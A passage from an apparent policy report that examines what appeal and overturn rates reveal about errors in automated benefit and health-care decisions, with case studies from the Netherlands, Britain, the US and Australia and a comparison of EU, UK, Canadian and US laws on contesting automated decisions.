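From 2015 the judges increasingly encouraged settlements, and about 100 cases ended that way. Those parents got a tolerable result. But the review concluded that the settlements probably distracted the division from changing the rule, and because the division didn't record them, the district courts didn't know that parents who appealed further could get better terms.

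Parents won on some other points. In March 2017 the division ruled that the office had acted unlawfully when it abruptly stopped payments to parents in one of the group investigations. A specialist in the office then wrote a highly critical memo, but the tax authority did not act on it. As in Norway and Australia, the agency could lose an important case and continue as before.

In October 2019 the division changed its interpretation of the law and required proportionate repayments. It cited the many similar cases before it and reports by the national ombudsman and a government advisory council on the damage that strict enforcement could do to families. It also allowed parents who had lost under the old interpretation to ask for a new decision. Two years later it admitted that it could and should have changed its interpretation sooner, and apologised.

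The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider scandal. That number includes people harmed by the investigations and by harsh debt collection, so it doesn't measure the effect of the strict rule alone.

#### Were the decisions wrong before 2019?

Until October 2019, the highest court held that the benefits office was applying the rules correctly. The couple with the €2,174 gap had therefore received the right decision under the court's interpretation at the time but the wrong one under its later interpretation, even though the relevant law had not changed.

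Most Dutch legal scholars who have written about the question think the earlier reading was mistaken, though a minority defend it. But the review notes that scholars didn't criticise the approach until October 2019. If the majority is right, the courts left wrong decisions in place for eight years.

An overturn rate would not have shown this, because parents who challenged only the strict rule had almost no chance of winning. The benefits office would have looked more accurate as judges applied the mistaken reading more consistently.

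### Child benefit and travel records in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. To find people who had left without telling it, HMRC began using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The records showed who had apparently flown out of the country and stayed away for at least 12 weeks.

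HMRC tested this in 2024. It sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, got back about 4,300 matches, and ruled some out after checking payroll records for current jobs in Britain. It then stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove they lived there. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the results with those of the larger operation HMRC began in August 2025.

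| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed as entitled | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed as not entitled | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| People cleared or found entitled after HMRC stopped their payments | 1,411 | 14,156 |

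HMRC considered the pilot a success because 61% of the people whose payments it stopped weren't entitled to them, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. But it had wrongly stopped payments to the other 39%. At that rate, 23,794 suspensions would affect about 9,200 families who were entitled to the money. HMRC had expected these families to face what it called a "small additional administrational burden".

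In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to about 14,200 such families, or 59% of the total. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they weren't available in time, and it judged the payroll check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. Officials therefore moved the check to the end of the process, so people with a British job lost their payments before HMRC looked into the match. In the pilot, they had mostly kept their money during that time.

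The travel records were unreliable on their own. They included people who had booked a flight but never boarded, such as a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The matching also missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came back by ferry or train, or by road from the Republic to Northern Ireland. The rollout searched five years of records instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only later. Some of the children hadn't been born when their parents were supposedly abroad.

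HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. That person usually had little information beyond the match, so their involvement gave the family little protection.

#### How families got their payments back

These families had a right to ask for a reconsideration and then appeal, but only after HMRC had reached a final decision on their entitlement. Most phoned HMRC instead, which handled 132 calls from affected claimants in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Formal complaints about child benefit as a whole didn't rise, so a manager who watched only those would have missed the problem.

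The Detail, a Northern Irish news website, and the Guardian reported the errors, and MPs on the Treasury Committee demanded answers, as The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October and stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. It then ran a simpler payroll check on everyone whose payments it had stopped. By mid-November the check had led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments, whether or not the family had complained.

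Because HMRC investigated every case, the 59% covers everyone whose payments it stopped, whereas an overturn rate covers only people who appealed. The figure isn't exact, because HMRC began to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, so some of those it cleared may not have been entitled. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been entitled parents deterred by the paperwork. Families who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

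At least 507 people had asked HMRC to reconsider its initial decision that they were ineligible and were still waiting for an answer in April 2026. They were about one in 19 of those it had initially judged ineligible.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, at first with only 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records before writing to anyone, and gives families a month to reply before it stops their payments. It has also added ferry and rail records. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so it had a real problem to solve. The pilot had already shown that HMRC could find many of the right people while stopping fewer payments by mistake.

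### What ended each error?

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit | British child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged annual pay and raised debts | Inferred fraud from mismatched records | Scored applications for officials to check | Matched claimants to travel records |
| People or cases affected | Over 500,000 people | 53,633 fraud findings | Over 40,000 recognised victims | 23,794 suspensions |
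| Known challenges | About 545 tribunal decisions on averaging | Total unknown; poor notice prevented some | 1,875 appeals to the highest court | At least 507 reconsiderations |
| What reviewers decided | Most rejected averaging | Upheld 8% of fraud findings | Accepted the strict rule until 2019 | Had yet to decide those 507 in April 2026 |
| What ended the error | A public court case | A lawsuit and a state audit | A change of mind by the judges, after outside reports | Phone calls, journalists and MPs |
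| How long it lasted | Over four years | 22 months | About eight years | About three months |

In the Netherlands, a court eventually ended the error while deciding ordinary appeals. But the same court had kept the error going, and it changed its position only after eight years and evidence from other institutions. In Australia, the first-tier tribunal found the error early but had no power to stop the department from repeating it. A better feedback system would have helped in Australia but done little in the Netherlands, because the benefits office would have heard that it was right.

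Britain's error lasted the shortest time, partly because its victims could easily recognise it. A mother in Belfast would know that HMRC was wrong to think she lived abroad, whereas Mia would have to find old payslips and understand how the program had used her annual pay to spot the error in her case. HMRC had also stopped thousands of payments within a few weeks, so many families complained about the same thing at once, and journalists could see a pattern that a tribunal hearing one case at a time might miss.

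Software caused the errors most directly in Michigan. MiDAS issued fraud findings based on mismatched records and unanswered questions, but fraud requires intent, which neither of these shows. Managers had still chosen to let it make these findings without human review, and the poor notices made its mistakes much harder to challenge.

In Australia the program worked as its designers intended. Officials could have averaged Mia's pay by hand and demanded the same unlawful debt. Automation let the department do this to hundreds of thousands of people without paying staff to investigate them. But the people who chose the method, and kept it after losing at the tribunal, had legal advice against it.

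The British failure combined weak data with poor management. The data had the same basic weakness in the pilot, but the payroll check protected some of the people wrongly identified. HMRC's internal auditors found that staff had dropped this check without formally assessing the risk, and that nobody had overall responsibility for the operation.

In the Netherlands, a fairer risk model would have spread the checks more evenly but would not have reduced any repayment. The couple with the €2,174 gap would still have owed €15,937 if an official had selected their file at random. A proportionate rule would have reduced their debt to about €2,174 even if a discriminatory model had selected them, although they would still have had good reason to object to how the office chose them.

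## What do appeals show about algorithms used to refuse health and social care?

Winning an appeal is worth less in health care than in benefits, and a refusal that nobody appeals can do more harm. Most of the families whose child benefit HMRC wrongly stopped got their payments back, but a patient who leaves a nursing home too early, or has a cancer scan five weeks late, can't recover the lost time.

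Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of those it covers are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits in return for a fixed payment per patient, so an insurer that approves less care keeps more money. Insurers control costs partly through prior authorization, which requires doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. Many insurers now use software to help review these requests.

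### Four in five appeals succeed

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest full counts. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

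That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. The successes were 9% of all denials and 0.7% of all requests. An insurer can therefore cite 0.7% while its critics cite the 80.7% of appeals that succeeded, much as ministers and campaigners choose between 3% and 65% for PIP.

Dawn's appeal went to a tribunal, but insurers decide these appeals themselves. That makes the process more like mandatory reconsideration, where the DWP changes only 16% of its initial decisions on PIP. Insurers may reverse so many denials because the first decisions were bad. As KFF points out, the original request may also have lacked documents that the doctor then sent with the appeal.

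Another possible reason is automatic outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans that individuals buy on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the other two kinds of plan has automatic outside review. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may review their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will see the ones they uphold. But patients and treatments differ across the three kinds of plan, so the comparison doesn't prove that automatic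 review causes the higher reversal rate.

The 67% is the newest figure for Medicare Advantage, but it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%, because it covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests. The insurers had to publish percentages but not the counts behind them, so KFF weighted each percentage by the insurer's membership. An insurer with many members and few appeals therefore affects the 67% more than it would affect the 2024 figures.

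Denial rates can also mislead, because insurers differ in how many requests they receive per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance, another large insurer, denied 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so each denied roughly 13 requests for every 100 members. Elevance's lower rate may mean only that it makes doctors ask permission for more services that it nearly always approves.

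### What a random sample of denials found

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 250 denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them, that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. It excluded three as ineligible. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the other 247, and doctors read the medical records when the dispute was about whether the patient needed the treatment.

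The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 19.3%. Insurers had reversed some of these denials within three months, amounting to 2.8% of all denials.

According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, the same year as the sample, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

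| For every 1,000 denials in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed | 75 |
| Reversed on appeal | At least 60 |
| Met Medicare's rules, according to the sample | 133 (likely range 89 to 193) |
| Met the rules, and the insurer reversed the denial within three months | 28 (likely range 14 to 57) |
| Met the rules, but still denied after three months | About 105 |

The investigators found that 133 of every 1,000 denied requests met the rules. If the success rate on appeal had applied to all denials, they would have found about 800. The appeals gave a poor estimate because the 75 denials that people appealed were not typical of the 1,000.

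(The first two rows cover every insurer for the whole year, and the others cover 15 insurers for one week, so small differences between them mean little.)

The table also shows that insurers had reversed only about a fifth of their denials of requests that met the rules. Yet whenever someone had appealed against one of those denials in the sample, the insurer had reversed it. The obstacle for these patients was getting as far as an appeal.

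It is less obvious why at least 60 denials were reversed when the investigators thought only 28 of them were for requests that met the rules. Chance could explain most of the gap, because the range around the 28 is wide. Missing documents could also explain it. Suppose an insurer denies a scan because the request contains no notes about the patient's symptoms, and the doctor sends the notes with an appeal. The insurer is right to reverse the denial, but an investigator who looked only at the original request would say the denial was correct.

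For the same reason, the 13.3% probably understates how many decisions were wrong. The investigators could judge only the records that insurers gave them. If a patient qualified for the scan but their doctor never sent the notes, the refusal would be wrong but consistent with the file, like Dawn's. The investigators also set a high bar for finding a mistake, since one doctor could conclude that a treatment was unnecessary but a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary.

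Insurers could object that some of the 13.3% were legitimate, because many of these denials applied the insurer's own clinical criteria, which were stricter than Medicare's, and the guidance at the time was unclear about how far insurers could do this. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its criteria allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rules had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred insurers from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so the share of denials that break Medicare's rules may have changed since 2019.

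If Medicare's rules forbid the five-year limit, it is a systematic error, because it would affect every member who had a cane and then needed a walker. The investigators also sampled refusals to pay for treatment already given, and one of these was caused by a programming fault. An insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and treated the provider as outside the network. After the investigators asked about this $108 claim, the insurer found that the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

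### Nursing homes and a 95% success rate

In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject with *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities. These facilities provide nursing and therapy to people who have left hospital but can't yet manage at home. PALTmed, a professional association, gives the main figures in its summary, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

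If those reversals were correct, at least 17% of all the denials were wrong, even if every unappealed denial was right. That is more than the inspector general's estimate for denials of every kind in 2019. The true share could be much higher. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the report as saying that the reversals raise "concerns about denials that were not appealed".

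A companion report covers two more expensive kinds of care. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. On appeal, they reversed only 36% and 43% of these denials, respectively, according to the American Hospital Association.

Judged only by success on appeal, nursing facility refusals would be the most worrying of the three, although insurers refuse long-term hospital care more than five times as often. The hospital refusals may be more accurate, or insurers may defend them harder because the care costs more. Appeal results can't distinguish between these explanations, because at this stage the insurer decides both whether to refuse care and whether to reverse the refusal.

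### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

None of these figures separates the denials that software influenced from the rest. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility, based on what happened to earlier patients. The program belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

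Former patients and the families of patients who had died sued in November 2023, after an investigation by the health news site STAT. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected, which is less than four hours for a 16-day stay.

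The complaint also alleged that the program had an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or federal judges reversed. It alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals are good evidence about those 18 patients, but the share of wrong denials among the 9,980 that weren't appealed could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

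A rate above 90% can be close to the true error rate, as Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings showed, but nobody seems to have published a similar check of nH Predict. The news site puresource-news says the inspector general's 2026 report found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth nursing home denials that patients appealed. That figure leaves out denials nobody appealed, and it concerns requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays that had already begun.

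Even a reversed denial doesn't show that the program's estimate was poor. Suppose nH Predict estimates 16 days for each of 100 people recovering from a broken hip, and half recover sooner while half need longer. That is a good forecast for planning beds. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 16, it cuts off up to 50 people too early, and all of them should win if they appeal. The mistake is treating a typical stay as a limit, and a more accurate program wouldn't fix it unless it could predict each person's recovery.

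UnitedHealth denies using the program this way. In a statement quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson said the tool is "a guide" to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The lawsuit may settle that dispute without establishing how many denials were wrong. A judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's promise, in its plan documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The outcome could therefore depend on whether physicians or the program made them, even if many of the physicians' decisions were medically mistaken or most of the program's were sound.

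The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also produce the records of its internal AI review board and of any staff incentives linked to the program. It doesn't have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the program, which an expert would need to test its accuracy directly. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, although a stricter policy applied by human reviewers could have had the same effect.

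The court has not yet decided whether the program made the decisions. In May 2026 it gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed on behalf of everyone affected (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). In August, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

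### WISeR brings prior approval to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has required prior approval for only a few services. In January 2026 the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need approval for more than a dozen procedures to be sure that Medicare will pay. These include steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, which CMS considers prone to fraud or waste.

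Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A human clinician must review every denial, so these are algorithm-assisted decisions. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS pays each company a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. If the patient later wins an appeal, the company loses its payment for that case.

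That last safeguard works only if people appeal. In 2022, traditional Medicare's existing prior approval scheme denied 72,029 requests, and appeals reversed 1,323 of those denials, according to KFF. If WISeR followed the same pattern, a company would lose its payment for fewer than two denials in every 100. CMS also cuts the pay of companies whose decisions score badly for accuracy and speed, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

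Appeals may be even rarer under WISeR because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, nobody can appeal against a refusal of approval on its own. The doctor must first carry out the procedure, bill Medicare and have the claim refused. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings, describes the same route. Even a doctor who is confident of winning risks not being paid, and a patient whose doctor won't take that risk has no denied claim to appeal against. DLA Piper also recalls that when CMS previously paid auditors contingency fees, the resulting denials led to a large backlog of appeals.

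A doctor can ask to discuss a refusal with a clinician instead. But a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), reports telephone waits of up to 90 minutes.

Some patients may not have known there was anything to challenge. In February, CMS told the Arizona contractor that, as far as it could tell, the company had sent no decision letters. It told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for a first decision was three days. Washington's contractor had sent some letters that were blank or incomplete. The New Jersey company took responsibility, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews.

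Published data on denials are limited. According to EFF's records, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, reviewers initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine. If both figures cover the same requests, people approved 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first. The clinicians may have been correcting the software, or the software may have approved the easy cases and left the rest to them.

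There are no published figures for appeals in the Medicare prior authorization pilot. In June, 31 House Democrats asked CMS how many refusals doctors had appealed and how many it had overturned. In their letter, quoted in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, they complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot.

The best evidence of WISeR's effect so far comes from changes in the use of services, not from denials. A study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Use of steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot didn't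 change significantly.

CMS chose these procedures because many patients gain little from them, so much of the fall may be what it intended. But some patients do benefit, and the totals don't show whether the procedures that weren't done would have helped. Some of the fall probably comes from doctors who stopped proposing a procedure because the paperwork was too much trouble. Overturn rates don't count those patients, because nobody submitted a request that could be refused and appealed.

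The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 but may end sooner. In July the Senate narrowly declined to take up a proposal to repeal it. The current government funding law expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

### Appeals that lead back to the same tool

An American patient who appeals can eventually reach someone who may decide that the treatment was necessary, regardless of the software's or the contractor's conclusion. Australia has designed social care tools whose results are harder to override on appeal.

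Since November 2025, Australia has used a formula to set how much publicly funded help older people get at home. An assessor asks each applicant questions from the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the formula converts the answers into one of eight main levels of funding, from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. When the programme began, assessors couldn't override the level, even if they thought it was clearly too low. The government wanted people with similar needs to get similar help wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. That is a serious argument, because human assessors and tribunal panels often disagree about the same person.

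The government planned something similar for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for more than 700,000 disabled people. According to press reports in December 2025, an assessor would interview each person using a standard tool called I-CAN, and the agency would calculate a budget from the results. Staff would have little or no discretion to adjust it. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that had rejected Robodebt's averaging, would no longer be able to set a different budget, only to send the person back for another assessment. The government again cited consistency, and said people would no longer have to collect expensive specialist reports to prove what they needed. Under the existing system, people who can afford such reports have an advantage.

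A new assessment can correct mistakes in what the first assessor recorded, but not flaws in the formula that sets the budget. Suppose a claimant, Leo, needs someone to turn him in bed three times a night, and the assessor records that he needs this once. He appeals, the tribunal orders a new assessment, and the second assessor records three times. The formula now gives him the right budget. But if the first assessor had recorded everything correctly and the formula gave too little weight to help at night, the second assessor would enter the same answers, and Leo would get the same budget after months of waiting.

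Sending people back can therefore correct a random error in the answers but not a systematic error in the formula. A tribunal with the power to set the budget could help Leo in both cases.

The wording of the law matters as much as the tribunal's formal powers. If the law entitles an older person to the help they need, a tribunal can check whether the funding level meets that need. But if the law entitles them to whatever level the formula produces, even a tribunal that can replace the decision has to use the formula, and can change only the answers entered into it. Inadequate funding would then be legally correct, just as a PIP award can follow every descriptor and still not cover a person's costs.

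An overturn rate can therefore overstate how many people gain from appealing. If the tribunal sends back 70 of every 100 cases and the agency gives 60 of those people the same budget again, the official rate could be 70% although only ten people gained anything. The statistics would need to record the final budget in each case.

If a tribunal can replace the result and Leo wins more help at night, others with the same needs who didn't appeal will still have the lower budget, and the government will lose the consistency it wanted. But the tribunal's ruling would at least show what the formula had missed. If many people won extra money for help at night, the agency could change the weight it gives to that help and recalculate everyone's budget.

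## What does the law let people contest when a decision is automated?

Leo can get an assessor to correct an answer but can't get anyone to reconsider the formula. Data protection and AI laws regulate how software is used in decisions but don't change the rules on entitlement. They cover whether people are told about the software, get an explanation, can reach a human being and can contest the result.

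We can compare these laws by imagining Dawn's claim with a model in place of the assessor and nothing else changed. The model processes her form and a transcript of her telephone call, then drafts her points. The transcript records that she goes to the shop most days and doesn't mention her sister, so the model proposes four points for journeys. A case manager compares the draft with the form, finds no conflict and signs the refusal. Dawn still has her ordinary appeal, in which a panel decides the claim afresh, so the value of the newer rights depends on how much they would add to that appeal.

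### Who made the decision under EU law?

Suppose Dawn lives in an EU country with a similar benefit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so the dispute would be about the word "solely". The agency could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the case manager signed the refusal.

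The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument about credit in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, such as the lender, made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case pointed out that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

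The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

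If a contractor ran the model and sent Dawn's points to the benefits agency, her case would closely resemble the SCHUFA case. If the agency ran the model itself, a court would have to decide whether the case manager's signature made the decision a human one. Either way, it would help to know how often case managers change a draft. If they sign 98 of every 100 drafts unchanged, the model is probably making the decisions, although careful officials would also change few drafts if the model were very good.

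Even if Dawn won this argument, the refusal could still be lawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. For contracts and consent, it guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's views and a right to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, which is the ground a benefits agency would normally rely on, it requires only "suitable measures" that legislators choose. The regulation's preamble recommends the same three safeguards and adds an explanation. Because a disability score uses health data, the agency would also need Dawn's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

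### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

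This kind of explanation could show Dawn which fact was missing and why it mattered. For example, the letter might say, "If you could not follow a familiar route without another person, you would have scored twelve points."

But the agency would have to pick that variation from dozens, and nothing in Dawn's file suggests choosing it over the others. A letter stating how many points she would get if she couldn't walk 20 metres might satisfy the court without helping her. The agency could avoid having to choose by listing every higher descriptor for each activity, with its points, although a long list would put some readers off.

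### A right to an explanation that has barely begun

The EU's AI Act gives Dawn a separate right that applies even if the decision wasn't "solely" automated. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions made "on the basis of the output", so it would still apply with the case manager's signature on the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people qualify for public benefits.

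Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). A developer can exempt a system that only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Scoring a person's health and abilities counts as profiling.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. It gives Dawn a right to an explanation about high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The amending law from the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed those rules but not Article 86.

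The Act will cover a system already in use on the start date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduced its model in November 2027 and made no significant design changes might owe Dawn no explanation under Article 86 for almost three years. Even then, she would have a right only to an explanation, not to a human review or a new decision.

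The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider reform. The member states' first draft compromise left Article 22 alone, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

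### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These apply from 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in a passage quoted by Inside Privacy. Under a right of challenge, an organisation can usually automate a decision without the legal justification that a prohibition requires, and the people affected have to object.

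This matters more to someone refused a loan than to Dawn because, as the law firm Wiggin notes, strict limits remain on automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If the refusal counts as solely automated, the agency must also give Dawn information about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, human involvement is meaningful only if the person involved can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The regulator, the ICO, set out its interpretation in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and consulted on it until the end of May. The ICO's draft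 impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Dawn's case manager sees the draft refusal before it goes out and can change the points. Dawn gets the four safeguards if the case manager signs a batch of refusals unread, but probably not if she reads the form and thinks about it, because that would count as meaningful involvement. Dawn scores four points either way, because the file doesn't mention her sister. The test depends on how the official worked, so Dawn has fewer rights when a careful official misses the error than when a careless one does.

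The test would be more useful against cases like HMRC's suspension of child benefit, in which staff stopped payments with little evidence beyond a travel match. The new articles came into force too late for the families whose payments HMRC stopped in 2025. But if HMRC did the same today, it would have to show that the employee had some realistic basis for leaving a payment in place.

### Canada and the United States

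Canada avoids most of the argument about signatures. The federal government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers software that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment, so it would apply to a model that only drafts Dawn's points. Before using the model, a department rates its likely impact on a four-level scale and publishes the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Someone refused a benefit should get a meaningful explanation, with the decision or on request, depending on the level.

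The directive also requires departments to test their systems for bias and monitor the results, whether or not anyone complains. But it creates no new appeal, and departments only have to tell people about the challenges they could already bring. The government is mainly responsible for enforcing the directive.

In the United States, a memorandum the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. This includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who use them and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They can use an existing appeal process for this. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 and left out its requirement that agencies notify people when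 AI contributed to a decision against them.

Americans who are denied federal disability benefits already get written reasons and can ask a judge to decide their claim from scratch, so the memorandum would add little for Dawn. The memorandum also doesn't bind state agencies such as the one that ran MiDAS in Michigan, or private insurers such as UnitedHealth.

| | Notice that software was used | Reasons | Human review | New decision |
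|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the refusal counts as automated | Yes | Yes, on request | Depends on the authorising law | Not guaranteed |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, or later for older systems | Yes, on request, once the system counts as high-risk | No | No |
| Britain, if nobody was meaningfully involved | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes, on request | Not guaranteed |
| Britain, if the case manager was meaningfully involved | Not under Articles 22A–22D | Not under Articles 22A–22D | Already happened | No |
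| Canada | Yes, except for systems with the least impact | Yes | Before the decision, at the top two levels | Only through existing appeals |
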